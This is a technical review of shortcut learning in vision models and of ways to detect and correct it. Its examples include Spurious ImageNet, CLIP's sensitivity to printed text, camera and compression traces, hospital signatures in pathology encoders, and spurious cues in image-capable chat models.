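They also started from a ResNet-50 trained to withstand malicious changes. Its score for a class is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image's embedding. For each class, the researchers applied principal component analysis to the weighted numbers, which finds the directions in which the training images of that class differ most. The score then splits exactly into one contribution per component, plus a constant:

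$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l}\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+\text{constant}$$

Here f_k(x) is the score of image x for class k, and α_l is the amount that component l adds to that score. To see what a component responds to, the researchers started from a plain grey image and changed it to make α_l as large as possible. For one component of "hummingbird", the resulting image showed a bird feeder but no bird.

For each class, they kept the ten components whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to that class. One person spent about 45 seconds per class looking at these images, the five training images with the highest α_l, and heat maps, and marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked them, leaving 322 components in 233 classes.

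The researchers then used the components to search OpenImages, which has 9 million photographs. For each of 100 features, they chose 75 photographs that showed the feature but not the class, and that at least two of four ImageNet classifiers wrongly assigned to the class. The resulting test set, Spurious ImageNet, contains feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars and eucalyptus without koalas. In their examples, some networks classified a bee on a feeder as a hummingbird, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

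A model's score is the probability that it rates a real photograph of the class higher than one showing only the feature, averaged over the 100 classes. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803 after training on ImageNet alone and 0.910 after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with separate classes for things such as flags and bird feeders. A CLIP ViT-L/14 with further training on ImageNet scored 0.912. Pretraining on captions therefore reduced reliance on these features about as much as pretraining on more labels, but this result doesn't cover zero-shot CLIP.

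The comparison may be unfair to models trained only on ImageNet, because four of them were used to select the photographs. But ResNet-101 wasn't used in the selection and still scored only 0.748, so selection can't explain all the low scores. CounterAnimal may instead be unfair to CLIP models, because one was used to select its photographs.

Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet. Neuhaus and colleagues found that the top five neurons for a class often respond to similar images, and that none of the five for "hummingbird" picks out the feeder. The two searches of the same dataset produced quite different lists, so each has probably missed many shortcuts.

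### Comparing CLIP's accuracy with and without an object

Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, searched for shortcuts in zero-shot CLIP. They gave an object detector a long list of object names and ran it on ImageNet photographs. For each class and each object, they calculated CLIP's accuracy on photographs with the object minus its accuracy on photographs without it. A person then has to judge whether the largest differences reflect shortcuts, because some attributes, such as the yellow of many taxis, legitimately belong to the class.

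CLIP ResNet-50's accuracy on baby pacifiers was 69.1 points lower when no baby was present, though a table in the same paper gives 62.1. The most common wrong answer was "water bottle". Accuracy was 45.2 points lower for can openers without a can, 18.5 for erasers without a hand, 15.2 for whistles without a ring and 8.4 for pencil sharpeners without a pencil.

Three of these five class names contain the name of the object: *baby* pacifier, *can* opener and *pencil* sharpener. The prompt "a photo of a baby pacifier" is probably closer to pictures of babies than "a photo of a pacifier" would be. Some of the effect may come from the wording, as it may with "waterbird" and "water snake". Repeating the test with "pacifier" would show how much. The photographs also differ in other ways. For example, a pacifier in a baby's mouth shows its front, while one on its own may lie at any angle.

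### Components of CLIP's embeddings

A detector can only find objects on its list. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, instead took candidates from CLIP's embeddings. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each embedding from a few reusable parts:

$$x\approx\sum_{i=1}^{30{,}000}a_i\,v_i+b$$

Here x is the embedding just before CLIP's final projection, and b is a constant. Each v_i is a component, and a_i is its strength in the image. At most 64 of the 30,000 strengths can be nonzero. To interpret a component, the researchers looked at the images in which it is strongest.

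They then estimated how much each component contributes to the similarity y between an image and a class prompt:

$$R_j=a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

R_j is approximately how much the similarity would fall without component j. To test the estimate, the researchers removed components in order of R_j. The similarity fell much faster than when they removed active components in random order.

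The search looks at images outside a class that CLIP wrongly matches strongly with the class name. It flags any component whose contribution is more than three standard deviations above its average for images in the class, and people then review the flagged components. For example, suppose a component for building machinery contributes 0.001 on average to the match between the prompt "crane" and photographs of the bird, with a standard deviation of 0.002. If CLIP wrongly matches a photograph of a building site strongly with "crane", and the component contributes 0.020 to that match, the method flags it because 0.020 is 9.5 standard deviations above the average.

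Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP ViT-B/16 and a fifth of ImageNet's training images to find over 220 failures of four kinds. They also tested whether fuller prompts, with the complete class name and several templates such as "an image of a …", would help. The last column shows how much the fuller prompts changed CLIP's ability to separate real images of the class from misleading ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

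| Kind of failure | Cases | Example | Change with fuller prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous word | 76 | "crane", a bird or a machine | +0.151 |
| Compound noun | 78 | "Egyptian cat", where one word may match alone | +0.055 |
| Printed text | 21 | a word visible in the picture | +0.117 |
| Visual co-occurrence | 57 | graffiti and "freight car" | −0.005 |

The first two kinds are mainly problems with the prompt. CLIP's label is correct when it classifies a machine on a building site as a crane, and a fuller class name specifies which meaning the user wants. Fuller prompts did not help with visual co-occurrence, where the class name is already clear. The 57 cases of this kind seem to include 50 from Neuhaus and colleagues, so the new search may have added only seven.

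### Printed text

CLIP learns to read because reading helps it match images with captions. A bakery's name, for example, may appear both on the sign in a photograph and in the caption. Many captions in a training batch might fit a shop front, but only one contains that name. Contrastive training therefore rewards the image encoder for embedding a printed word closer to the same word in a caption.

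A zero-shot prompt is also text, so a word in the picture can compete with the object. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI attached a handwritten paper label reading "iPod" to a Granny Smith apple. CLIP recognised the apple without the label but classified it as an iPod with the label on. The researchers called this a typographic attack. It requires no knowledge of the model's weights, and labelling an object is much easier than changing its background.

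Reading text helps a model sort book covers or find a shop, but it becomes a shortcut when the label should depend on the object alone. Dreyer and colleagues found components in CLIP ViT-L/14 for image captions, watermarks, car logos and the character "O" or "0", so printed text affects the embedding in several ways.

Dreyer and colleagues tested CLIP models up to a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B. Larger models did better, but size did not remove the problem. Longer prompts also helped, and they suggest this is because a short printed word matches a long prompt less closely than it matches a bare class name.

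Their tests did not include SigLIP 2 or DINOv2. SigLIP 2, like CLIP, is trained on images paired with text, so it could also learn to connect a printed word with its meaning. DINOv2 is trained without text and does not learn that connection, but it could still learn the look of writing as a visual pattern, as the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 did with the Chinese watermark on cartons.

### Prompts compared with linear classifiers

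Dreyer and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the same CLIP embeddings and tested them on the four kinds of failure. Zero-shot CLIP was less affected by visual co-occurrence than the linear classifiers were, but clearly more affected by ambiguous words and printed text.

This pattern makes sense because a linear classifier learns its classes from ImageNet training images. It learns "crane" from photographs of the bird, so the word's other meaning doesn't affect it, but it also learns to associate feeders with hummingbirds.

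However, the way the test images were chosen favours the same result. Most of the co-occurrence cases seem to come from Neuhaus and colleagues, who found them in classifiers trained on ImageNet. The cases with ambiguous words and printed text come from a search for errors that CLIP makes with prompts. Each method therefore did worst on images chosen because similar models got them wrong. A fairer test would take half the cases of each kind from each method's errors.

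### Concept circuits

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (September 2026) go further towards automatic discovery. They trained a sparse model to imitate the computations inside each layer of a vision transformer. The sparse model's weights show how strongly a concept in one layer, such as "graffiti", feeds into a concept in a later layer, such as "freight car". They call the resulting network of concepts a concept circuit.

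For a given class, the method finds the concept that most influences the class score. It then looks for other concepts that contribute strongly to that concept but rarely appear with it in images of the class from three datasets. On a supervised ViT-B/16, the method found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", shortcuts that Neuhaus and colleagues had already found. The paper shows discoveries for only these two classes, and the researchers acknowledge that a person still has to interpret the concepts.

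The rule can also fail in ways these examples don't show, because it treats a concept as "causal" if it feeds strongly into the class and often appears with it. It would probably classify water as causal for the waterbirds in Waterbirds, and it could classify a real but seldom visible feature of the object, such as a bird's spread tail, as spurious. The method is therefore best suited to shortcuts that are strong but uncommon, like the feeder, which is fully visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs.

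Other recent methods require more input from the user. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shows where in the images a suspected attribute affects the model, but the user must first name the attribute.

### Ruling out false discoveries

A search through thousands of candidates will find some apparent shortcuts by chance. If a researcher compared accuracy with and without 200 objects in each of 1,000 classes, and none of the objects had any effect, about 270 of the 200,000 comparisons would still show a drop of more than three standard errors. For an object that appears in only 30 photographs, with accuracy at 60%, three standard errors is about 27 points. The 69-point drop for pacifiers is far too large to be chance, but the 8-point drop for pencil sharpeners could be chance.

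Human review removes candidates that make no sense, but people may too readily accept plausible ones. Neuhaus and colleagues' second reviewer rejected only 15 of 337 candidates. Their new photographs are a stronger check, because they show the feature without the object and several networks make the same mistake on them. But they kept only photographs that at least two networks misclassified, so the results show that a feeder alone can trigger the label "hummingbird" but not how often it does. Measuring that would require collecting photographs of feeders without looking at any network's predictions.

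When Chen and colleagues removed the ten concepts that contribute most to each class, CLIP's average accuracy on 50 classes fell from 60% to 22%. It was 66% when they removed random concepts instead. The model clearly depends on the top concepts, but these include core features as well as shortcuts, and the drop in accuracy doesn't show which are which.

Editing the suspected feature is a more direct check. Neuhaus and colleagues used an image generator to add only the spurious features of another class to a photograph, and the network then predicted that class. The same check for pacifiers would be to remove the baby and keep the pacifier, or to hide the baby from the encoder, as Cluster-based Concept Importance does. Yang and colleagues instead relied on heat maps, which highlight the baby's face.

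## Camera and hospital traces: shortcuts that people cannot see

People can see a bird feeder or a watermark if they look for it. An embedding can also encode how an image was made, such as which camera took it, how strongly a website compressed it, or which laboratory stained the tissue it shows. These processes leave slight regularities in the pixels that people rarely notice and often cannot see. The regularities become shortcuts when they correlate with the label, for example when most of the tumours in a dataset come from one hospital.

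### Reading the camera from the embedding

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in 47 frozen encoders: 24 CLIP-type models trained on images with text, 11 supervised ImageNet networks, and 12 self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2, which learn from images without labels or captions.

The researchers saved ImageNet photographs with one of six JPEG settings, chosen at random, and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from each image's embedding. They did the same for three levels of sharpening and three of resizing. Random guessing would be correct 17% of the time for JPEG and 33% for the other two, but the best CLIP-type encoders exceeded 80% on all three. Supervised ConvNeXt networks also scored high, so architecture seems to matter as well as training. Self-supervised encoders generally scored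 lowest.

Encoders retain traces of the camera, but these are much fainter than the traces of compression. They are also harder to test for, because people use different cameras for different subjects, and a classifier could guess a long lens from the bird in the picture. To hide the subject, Ramos and colleagues masked the central 95% of each picture in a collection of 356,459 Flickr photographs with camera data. A classifier then had to identify which of nine makers produced the camera, a task where guessing would be right 11% of the time. It was right more than 20% of the time with every CLIP-type encoder and more than 30% with some. No self-supervised encoder passed 30%, and some supervised ones stayed below 20%.

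For each whole photograph, the researchers also counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours came from the same kind of camera (smartphone or not).

| Encoder | Training | Neighbours from the same kind of camera |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | Images and text | 70.0% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images and text | 59.0% |
| MoCo v3 ViT-B | Self-supervised | 58.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Supervised | 57.1% |
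| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Self-supervised | 54.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | Supervised | 53.1% |

CLIP stands out, but SigLIP is barely above MoCo v3. Some of CLIP's 70% may also reflect subject matter, since the contents of these photographs were visible.

### When the trace changes the answer

As with the background, a trace that a probe can detect in an embedding may not affect a classifier's answers. To measure its effect, Ramos and colleagues deliberately linked the processing to the label and used a classifier that gives each test image the most common label among its nearest neighbours.

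Suppose the test image is a strongly compressed photograph of a goldfinch. In the helpful version of the test, all the other goldfinches have the same strong compression and all other classes have weak compression. In the harmful version, the other goldfinches have weak compression and everything else has strong compression. The effect of the trace is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\Delta=\big|A_{\text{helpful}}-A_{\text{harmful}}\big|$$

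JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. CLIP-type encoders were the most sensitive and self-supervised ones the least. But when each reference image had a random setting, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when all images had the same setting. The encoders contained the same traces in both cases, but these did serious harm only when they were linked to the label.

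The linked test is extreme because it requires a different reference set for every test image. A nearest-neighbour classifier also cannot learn to ignore compression, whereas a linear probe could if enough of its training images broke the link.

The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph as a query, each encoder had to find the matching photograph among others. All the encoders did worse when the wrong candidates came from the same kind of camera as the query, and an encoder could fall from a near-perfect score to below 85%. CLIP-type encoders lost the most. All but one of the phone models date from 2018 or later, and the cameras date from 2014 or earlier, so people may also be able to see some of the differences between their photographs.

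### Why encoders keep these traces

In August 2026, the same group proposed a cause in *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026). They argue that processing and camera settings correlate with the subject of the image in the pretraining data, so training rewards an encoder for detecting them. In LAION's web images, for example, photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

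They measured the strength of such links with Cramér's V, which is 0 if two properties are unrelated and 1 if one fully determines the other:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\,s-1)}}$$

Here n is the number of images, r the number of classes and s the number of settings. χ² measures how far the count for each combination of class and setting is from the count expected if the two were unrelated. For JPEG settings, V was 0.047 in ImageNet and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, the larger version. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k encoded more information about processing and cameras, and their predictions depended more on that information. But both links between class and JPEG settings are weak, and the two datasets differ in many other ways.

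A controlled experiment by Stojnić and colleagues gives better evidence. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, saved a chosen share of each class's images with its assigned setting and the rest with random settings, and trained a ResNet-50 on them. When class and setting were not linked, a probe could barely identify the JPEG setting from the network's embeddings. As the link became stronger, the probe became more accurate and the compression trace had more influence on the network's predictions. Strong links lowered accuracy on the ordinary test images but raised it on test images with the same link. The network also encoded more about resizing and camera make, although only compression had been linked to class.

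Captions showed a similar pattern. When networks were trained with CLIP's loss on three sets of 6.4 million LAION images, the type of camera interfered more with their predictions if camera settings and caption topics were more strongly linked in the training data. In this experiment, how well a probe could recover the camera settings changed less consistently, with no clear increase as the link grew stronger.

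A result from a network trained on artificially generated pictures complicates the explanation. The pictures were all saved with the same JPEG setting, so compression could not predict the class. A probe still identified JPEG settings 29.9% of the time, compared with 37.3% for a network trained on ordinary ImageNet. The researchers suggest that image generators copy the traces in their own training photographs. Another possibility is that any network that detects fine texture will respond to compression, whether or not compression predicted a label.

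Ramos and colleagues had earlier pointed to a different cause. Self-supervised training usually blurs the images and changes their colours, while CLIP's training does not. When they added these changes to CLIP's training, it became much harder to tell from the embedding how an image had been processed, and the processing affected predictions much less. The effect on camera traces was smaller and less consistent. The two explanations are compatible, because training favours keeping a trace that is linked to the label, and blurring can remove the trace before the network learns it. Neither fully explains why SigLIP encodes less about JPEG than some other CLIP-type models, since SigLIP also trains without such strong changes.

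### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue to make the cells visible, and many hospitals now scan the slides. Laboratories use different dyes, procedures and scanners, so their scans differ in ways unrelated to the disease. Pathology encoders are vision foundation models trained on small patches of these scans.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested whether ten of these encoders group patches by biology or by hospital. They used 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch i, they found the k = 50 nearest neighbours and compared how many had the same cancer type y with how many came from the same centre c:

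$$R_k=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[y_j=y_i]}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[c_j=c_i]}$$

If 30 neighbours of a typical patch show the same cancer and 40 come from the same hospital, this robustness index is 0.75. The encoder Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and only Virchow2, at 1.2, scored above 1. An index well below 1 shows that the hospital shapes the embedding more than the cancer type does. Scoring near 1 isn't enough to make an encoder good, because in this dataset an encoder that arranged the patches at random would also score about 1.

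A linear classifier using Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the hospital 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time. Encoders that were better for one task tended to be better for the other. This could mean that the better encoders recognise cancers partly by hospital, or that they preserve more detail of every kind.

The errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier are more direct evidence that the signature affects diagnoses. De Jong and colleagues examined the neighbours that caused these errors, using the two cancer types with patches from all five hospitals. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from the same hospital as the misclassified patch, compared with the 20% expected if the hospital had no influence.

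#### PathoROB

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, June 2026) presents a larger benchmark, PathoROB, with about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped to develop it, all 20 encoders tested had robustness deficits, and the hospital could be predicted from their embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

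*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which introduces a test for prostate cancer models, reports that robustness scores in an earlier version of the study ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. A score of 1 appears to mean full robustness on this scale, so these scores are not comparable with Virchow2's 1.2 on the older index. Encoders trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.69. Encoder rankings also seem fairly stable. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compared 20 encoders with a different measure and found a correlation of about 0.90 between their rankings on different datasets.

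BIFOLD lists encoders trained on images and text among the most robust, whereas CLIP-type encoders were the most sensitive to camera and processing traces. One possible reason is that a pathology report describes the tissue, so learning the stain helps the encoder little. By contrast, self-supervised training teaches the encoder to match two views of the same patch, and both views contain the same hospital's traces unless training changes the colours enough. These studies did not test this explanation, but the contrast shows that captions do not always make an encoder more likely to rely on such shortcuts.

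### Why a random split hides the problem

Suppose hospital A treats cancer patients and hospital B mostly screens healthy people. A developer has 2,400 slides, trains on 2,000 of them and tests on the other 400, chosen at random. The table also shows a second test set of 400 slides, in which hospital and diagnosis are unrelated, and the accuracies of two invented classifiers.

| Group | Training | Random test | Unlinked test | Classifier that uses the hospital | Classifier that ignores it |
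|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 900 | 180 | 100 | 98% | 90% |
| Normal, hospital A | 100 | 20 | 100 | 60% | 90% |
| Tumour, hospital B | 100 | 20 | 100 | 60% | 90% |
| Normal, hospital B | 900 | 180 | 100 | 98% | 90% |
| All | 2,000 | 400 | 400 | | |

The random test preserves the link between hospital and diagnosis, so using the shortcut raises accuracy on it, just as in training. On this test, the classifier that uses the hospital is right 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2% of the time, and the other classifier 90%, so the developer will choose the one with the shortcut. On the unlinked test, its accuracy falls to 79%, while the other classifier stays at 90%.

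Keeping each patient's slides on one side of the split doesn't help, because each hospital still has the same mix of diagnoses in training and test. Reporting accuracy separately for the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis would reveal the shortcut, but only if someone recorded which hospital each slide came from, and here only 40 random test slides break the link between hospital and diagnosis. If every tumour slide came from hospital A and every normal slide from hospital B, no test slides would break it. Testing at a third hospital is useful, but a drop in accuracy there could also be due to different patients or harder cases.

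#### A COVID-19 classifier with 40% false alarms

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to detect COVID in chest X-rays, using embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. All 272 COVID-positive training images came from a collection on GitHub. Of the 2,720 negative images, 2,552 came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 168 from GitHub. These numbers are from the preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*; the journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

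The test set had 70 positive and 70 negative images, with 25 of the negatives from GitHub. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative images, was 88.6%. A rule that called every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would have reached 82.1%. The classifier got every NIH image right, but on the GitHub images its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly called 40% of the negatives positive. Because there were only 25 GitHub negatives, the 40% has a margin of error of about 19 points.

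The test set included only 45 NIH images, so 36% of its negatives came from GitHub, compared with 6% in training. If the test set had matched the training proportions, the same classifier would have raised false alarms for about 2.5% of all negatives, instead of the 14% the researchers measured.

To see whether the encoder contributed to the problem, Kauffmann and colleagues measured how much each pair of image regions contributed to the similarity of two embeddings. In their examples, two COVID-positive X-rays had similar embeddings largely because both contained written annotations. Unlike a stain or a JPEG setting, these marks are visible, but people who check only overall accuracy have no reason to look for them. Erasing the annotations and classifying the X-rays again would show how many of the false alarms they cause.

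### Corrections and what they cost

Stojnić and colleagues tried two corrections on a ResNet-50. One adds blur, colour changes and greyscale images during training. The other keeps the trained network unchanged and adds a linear layer after it. A classifier learns to identify the JPEG setting from the layer's output, and the layer then learns to make that classifier fail while keeping each embedding close to the original. Training alternates between the classifier and the layer for ten rounds. In the table, "effect" is the difference between the helpful and harmful versions of a test, in percentage points.

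| Correction | ImageNet accuracy | JPEG setting identified | Effect of JPEG | Effect of resizing | Effect of camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 37.3% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Changed images in training | 77.3% | 30.7% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 77.2% | 31.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 24.7% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Using both corrections lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. It almost eliminated the effect of JPEG compression, even though a probe could still identify the setting more often than by guessing (17%).

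The added layer learned only from JPEG settings but also reduced the effects of resizing and camera type. But on UrbanCars, Li and colleagues had found that suppressing one shortcut strengthened another. The results may differ because compression, resizing and cameras all affect the same fine detail, while a car's background and the object next to it are separate parts of the image.

On released encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2, the added layer preserved or slightly improved ImageNet accuracy. It often improved results on sketches, artistic renderings and corrupted photographs, especially for CLIP-type encoders, though it sometimes hurt DINOv2. The layer may also make encoders worse at detecting AI-generated images, since the networks that were more sensitive to these traces were better at that task.

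Kauffmann and colleagues corrected CLIP's reliance on printed text by removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to it. Before the correction, adding a logo to photographs of trucks lowered the accuracy of a classifier on CLIP's embeddings from 85.0% to 80.5%. Afterward, accuracy was 85.2% without the logo and 85.0% with it. They did not report how well the corrected encoder could still recognize text, which matters for sorting documents or shop signs.

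They also tested PatchCore, which uses a pretrained network to find manufacturing defects. Changing only the method for shrinking the photographs lowered its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring the input slightly raised the scores to 0.97 and 0.96. Here the blur did not hurt detection, presumably because the defects were large enough to remain visible.

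#### Corrections for pathology

Two common corrections in pathology are stain normalisation, which gives all slides similar colours, and batch correction, which removes differences between hospitals from the embeddings. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that even combining the two did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across hospitals in the PathoROB study. Batch correction can also remove information about the disease. In the invented example, 90% of hospital A's slides show tumours and 10% of hospital B's do, so making the two hospitals' average embeddings equal would remove much of the difference between tumour and normal tissue.

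Retraining the encoder has given better results. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that a new training recipe raised the average PathoROB index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved their performance on other tasks. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on using strongly altered images and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information. Both results mainly concern the embeddings, so a hospital would still need an unlinked test of its own classifier.

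Some corrections rely on a person to recognise the shortcut. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, generate pairs of pictures that show which changes reverse a classifier's answer, and a person marks the changes that should not matter. In a test with freight and passenger cars, the method revealed a shortcut based on railway tracks, and correcting it raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. A person can easily see that railway tracks should not matter, but might not notice a slight change in compression or know whether a change in colour comes from the stain or the disease.

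For a single diagnostic task, a few slides with varied stains may be enough to teach a classifier to ignore stain. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several pathology encoders, including Virchow, performed well under these changes, particularly when the training data included a small number of slides with varied stains. Because the same diagnosis then appears in different colours, the classifier can learn to ignore the stain even if the embedding still records it.

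## Chat models that accept images

A chat model that accepts images answers questions about a photograph in ordinary language, so the user doesn't have to choose class prompts or train a classifier. Most have three parts. An image encoder, often CLIP's, computes an embedding for each patch of the image. A connecting layer converts these embeddings into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then generates an answer word by word from the converted embeddings and the user's question. In Qwen2-VL, for example, the encoder's patches are 14 × 14 pixels and the connecting layer merges each 2 × 2 block of patches, so the language model gets one embedding for every 28 × 28 pixels.

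A shortcut can enter through the image encoder or the language model. Suppose someone shows the model a photo of a duck on a forest path and asks which bird it is. The encoder mixes information between patches, so the embeddings of the duck's patches may contain information about the forest. The language model has also learned from text that ducks are usually found near ponds and pheasants in woods. If the bird is hard to make out, this association can lead the model to answer "pheasant", even if the encoder has kept bird and background separate. Both routes can produce the same wrong answer, so the answer alone doesn't show where the error came from.

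The newest models in the tests below are Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5-9B. None of the tests includes the strongest models of late 2026.

### SpurLens: missed objects and invented ones

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, search for cues that make a chat model miss an object or report one that isn't there. Their study first appeared as "Seeing What's Not There", and the 2026 version adds Qwen3.5-9B. For each object, the search has four steps:

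1. GPT-4 suggests 32 things that often appear in pictures of the object. It then answers further questions that remove suggestions such as parts of the object and things that are hard to detect.
2. An object detector looks for each suspected cue in every picture. A picture's score is the detector's highest confidence that the cue is there, or zero if it finds none.
3. The chat model sees the K pictures with the highest scores and the K with the lowest, where K is 50 or 100. For each picture, it answers three yes-or-no questions, all asking whether the object is present.
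4. The cue with the largest difference between the two sets counts as the object's strongest cue.

If a(x) is the share of "yes" answers for picture x, the difference is

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x\in\text{top }K}a(x)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x\in\text{bottom }K}a(x)$$

A positive gap means the model misses the object more often when the cue is absent or, for pictures without the object, wrongly reports one more often when the cue is present. Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

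The table gives average results for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object.

| Model | Object recognised, cue present | Object recognised, cue absent | Object invented, cue present | Object invented, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
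| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Qwen3.5 looks better than Qwen2-VL here but worse on 100 ImageNet classes, where it falsely reported objects in 18.8% of the pictures with the cue, compared with 12.1% for Qwen2-VL. The researchers warn against using these figures to compare models directly, because the search picks the strongest cue separately for each model and two models may be tested on different pictures.

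#### How much of the gap comes from the search

Picking the largest of many accuracy gaps exaggerates the result. Suppose a model recognises an object in 88% of pictures regardless of what else they show, so the true gap is zero. With 100 pictures in each set, the measured gap between two sets has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the largest of 16 such gaps averages about 8 points.

Hosseini and colleagues checked this by ranking the pictures at random 16 times and keeping the largest gap. On COCO, the random rankings gave recognition gaps of 8.4 to 10.6 points, compared with 14.8 to 20.4 for the suspected cues. HardImageNet is a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong cues. Qwen2-VL's gap on it was 5.9 points with the suspected cues and 5.3 with random rankings, so there is almost no sign of an effect. They report no random ranking for Qwen3.5, but by the calculation above, its 10.5-point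 gap on COCO is only three or four points more than chance would produce.

The evidence for invented objects is stronger. If Qwen2-VL invented objects in about 3% of pictures regardless of the cue, the search would produce a gap of roughly 4 points, but the measured gap is 11.7 points. Missing labels may account for some of this gap. The researchers left out keyboards, dining tables and sports balls because COCO often fails to label them, and the same problem could affect other objects that often appear near their cues.

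A second experiment avoids the search by using photographs from Spurious ImageNet that show a cue without its object, such as a feeder without hummingbirds. Qwen2-VL falsely detected the object in 9.5% of these photographs and in 1.1% of random photographs from other classes. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 3.2% and 0.3%. The Spurious ImageNet photographs had all misled ImageNet classifiers, but they were not chosen for their effect on chat models.

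### Chat models on Waterbirds and CelebA

Hosseini and colleagues also asked three open models whether each Waterbirds picture shows a waterbird, after giving them the benchmark's list of waterbirds.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |
| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |

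A mismatched background lowered accuracy by 13 to 46 points for waterbirds and by 22 to 32 for landbirds. LLaVA is also biased toward answering "no" and Llama toward answering "yes", which lowers their worst-group accuracy further. The researchers consider Waterbirds a poor test for chat models, partly because the pasted birds look unnatural, but they look unnatural in all four groups.

On CelebA, Qwen2-VL correctly identified 96.6% of the blond men as blond, compared with 41.1% for the ordinarily trained ResNet-50. It did worst on women who are not blond, with 74.8% accuracy. It may associate women with blond hair, but in many of the disputed photographs the hair colour is unclear even to people.

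### Telling the model to ignore the background

Users can tell a chat model to ignore an image's background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, gave this instruction to Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and asked it whether each Waterbirds image showed a landbird or a waterbird species. Its accuracy was 86.5% on the test images overall and 70.6% in its worst group. ViT-bigG/14, a large CLIP model, reached 60.0% overall and 31.5% in its worst group when given only the class names.

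The researchers report that Qwen3-VL performs significantly worse without the instruction, but they don't say by how much. The instruction doesn't solve the problem, however. The researchers' own method, which trains a ResNet-50 on birds with swapped backgrounds, reached 93.0% in the worst group, though that network had the advantage of training on Waterbirds.

Even with the instruction, Qwen3-VL had lower worst-group accuracy than CLIP on each of six versions of Spawrious, the test with dog breeds in different landscapes. Its accuracy ranged from 72.8% to 85.7%, while CLIP's ranged from 79.6% to 92.4%. Roder and Schweighofer attribute the good results of both models to the many dog pictures in their pretraining data. The models may make their remaining errors because they confuse breeds for reasons that have little to do with the scenery.

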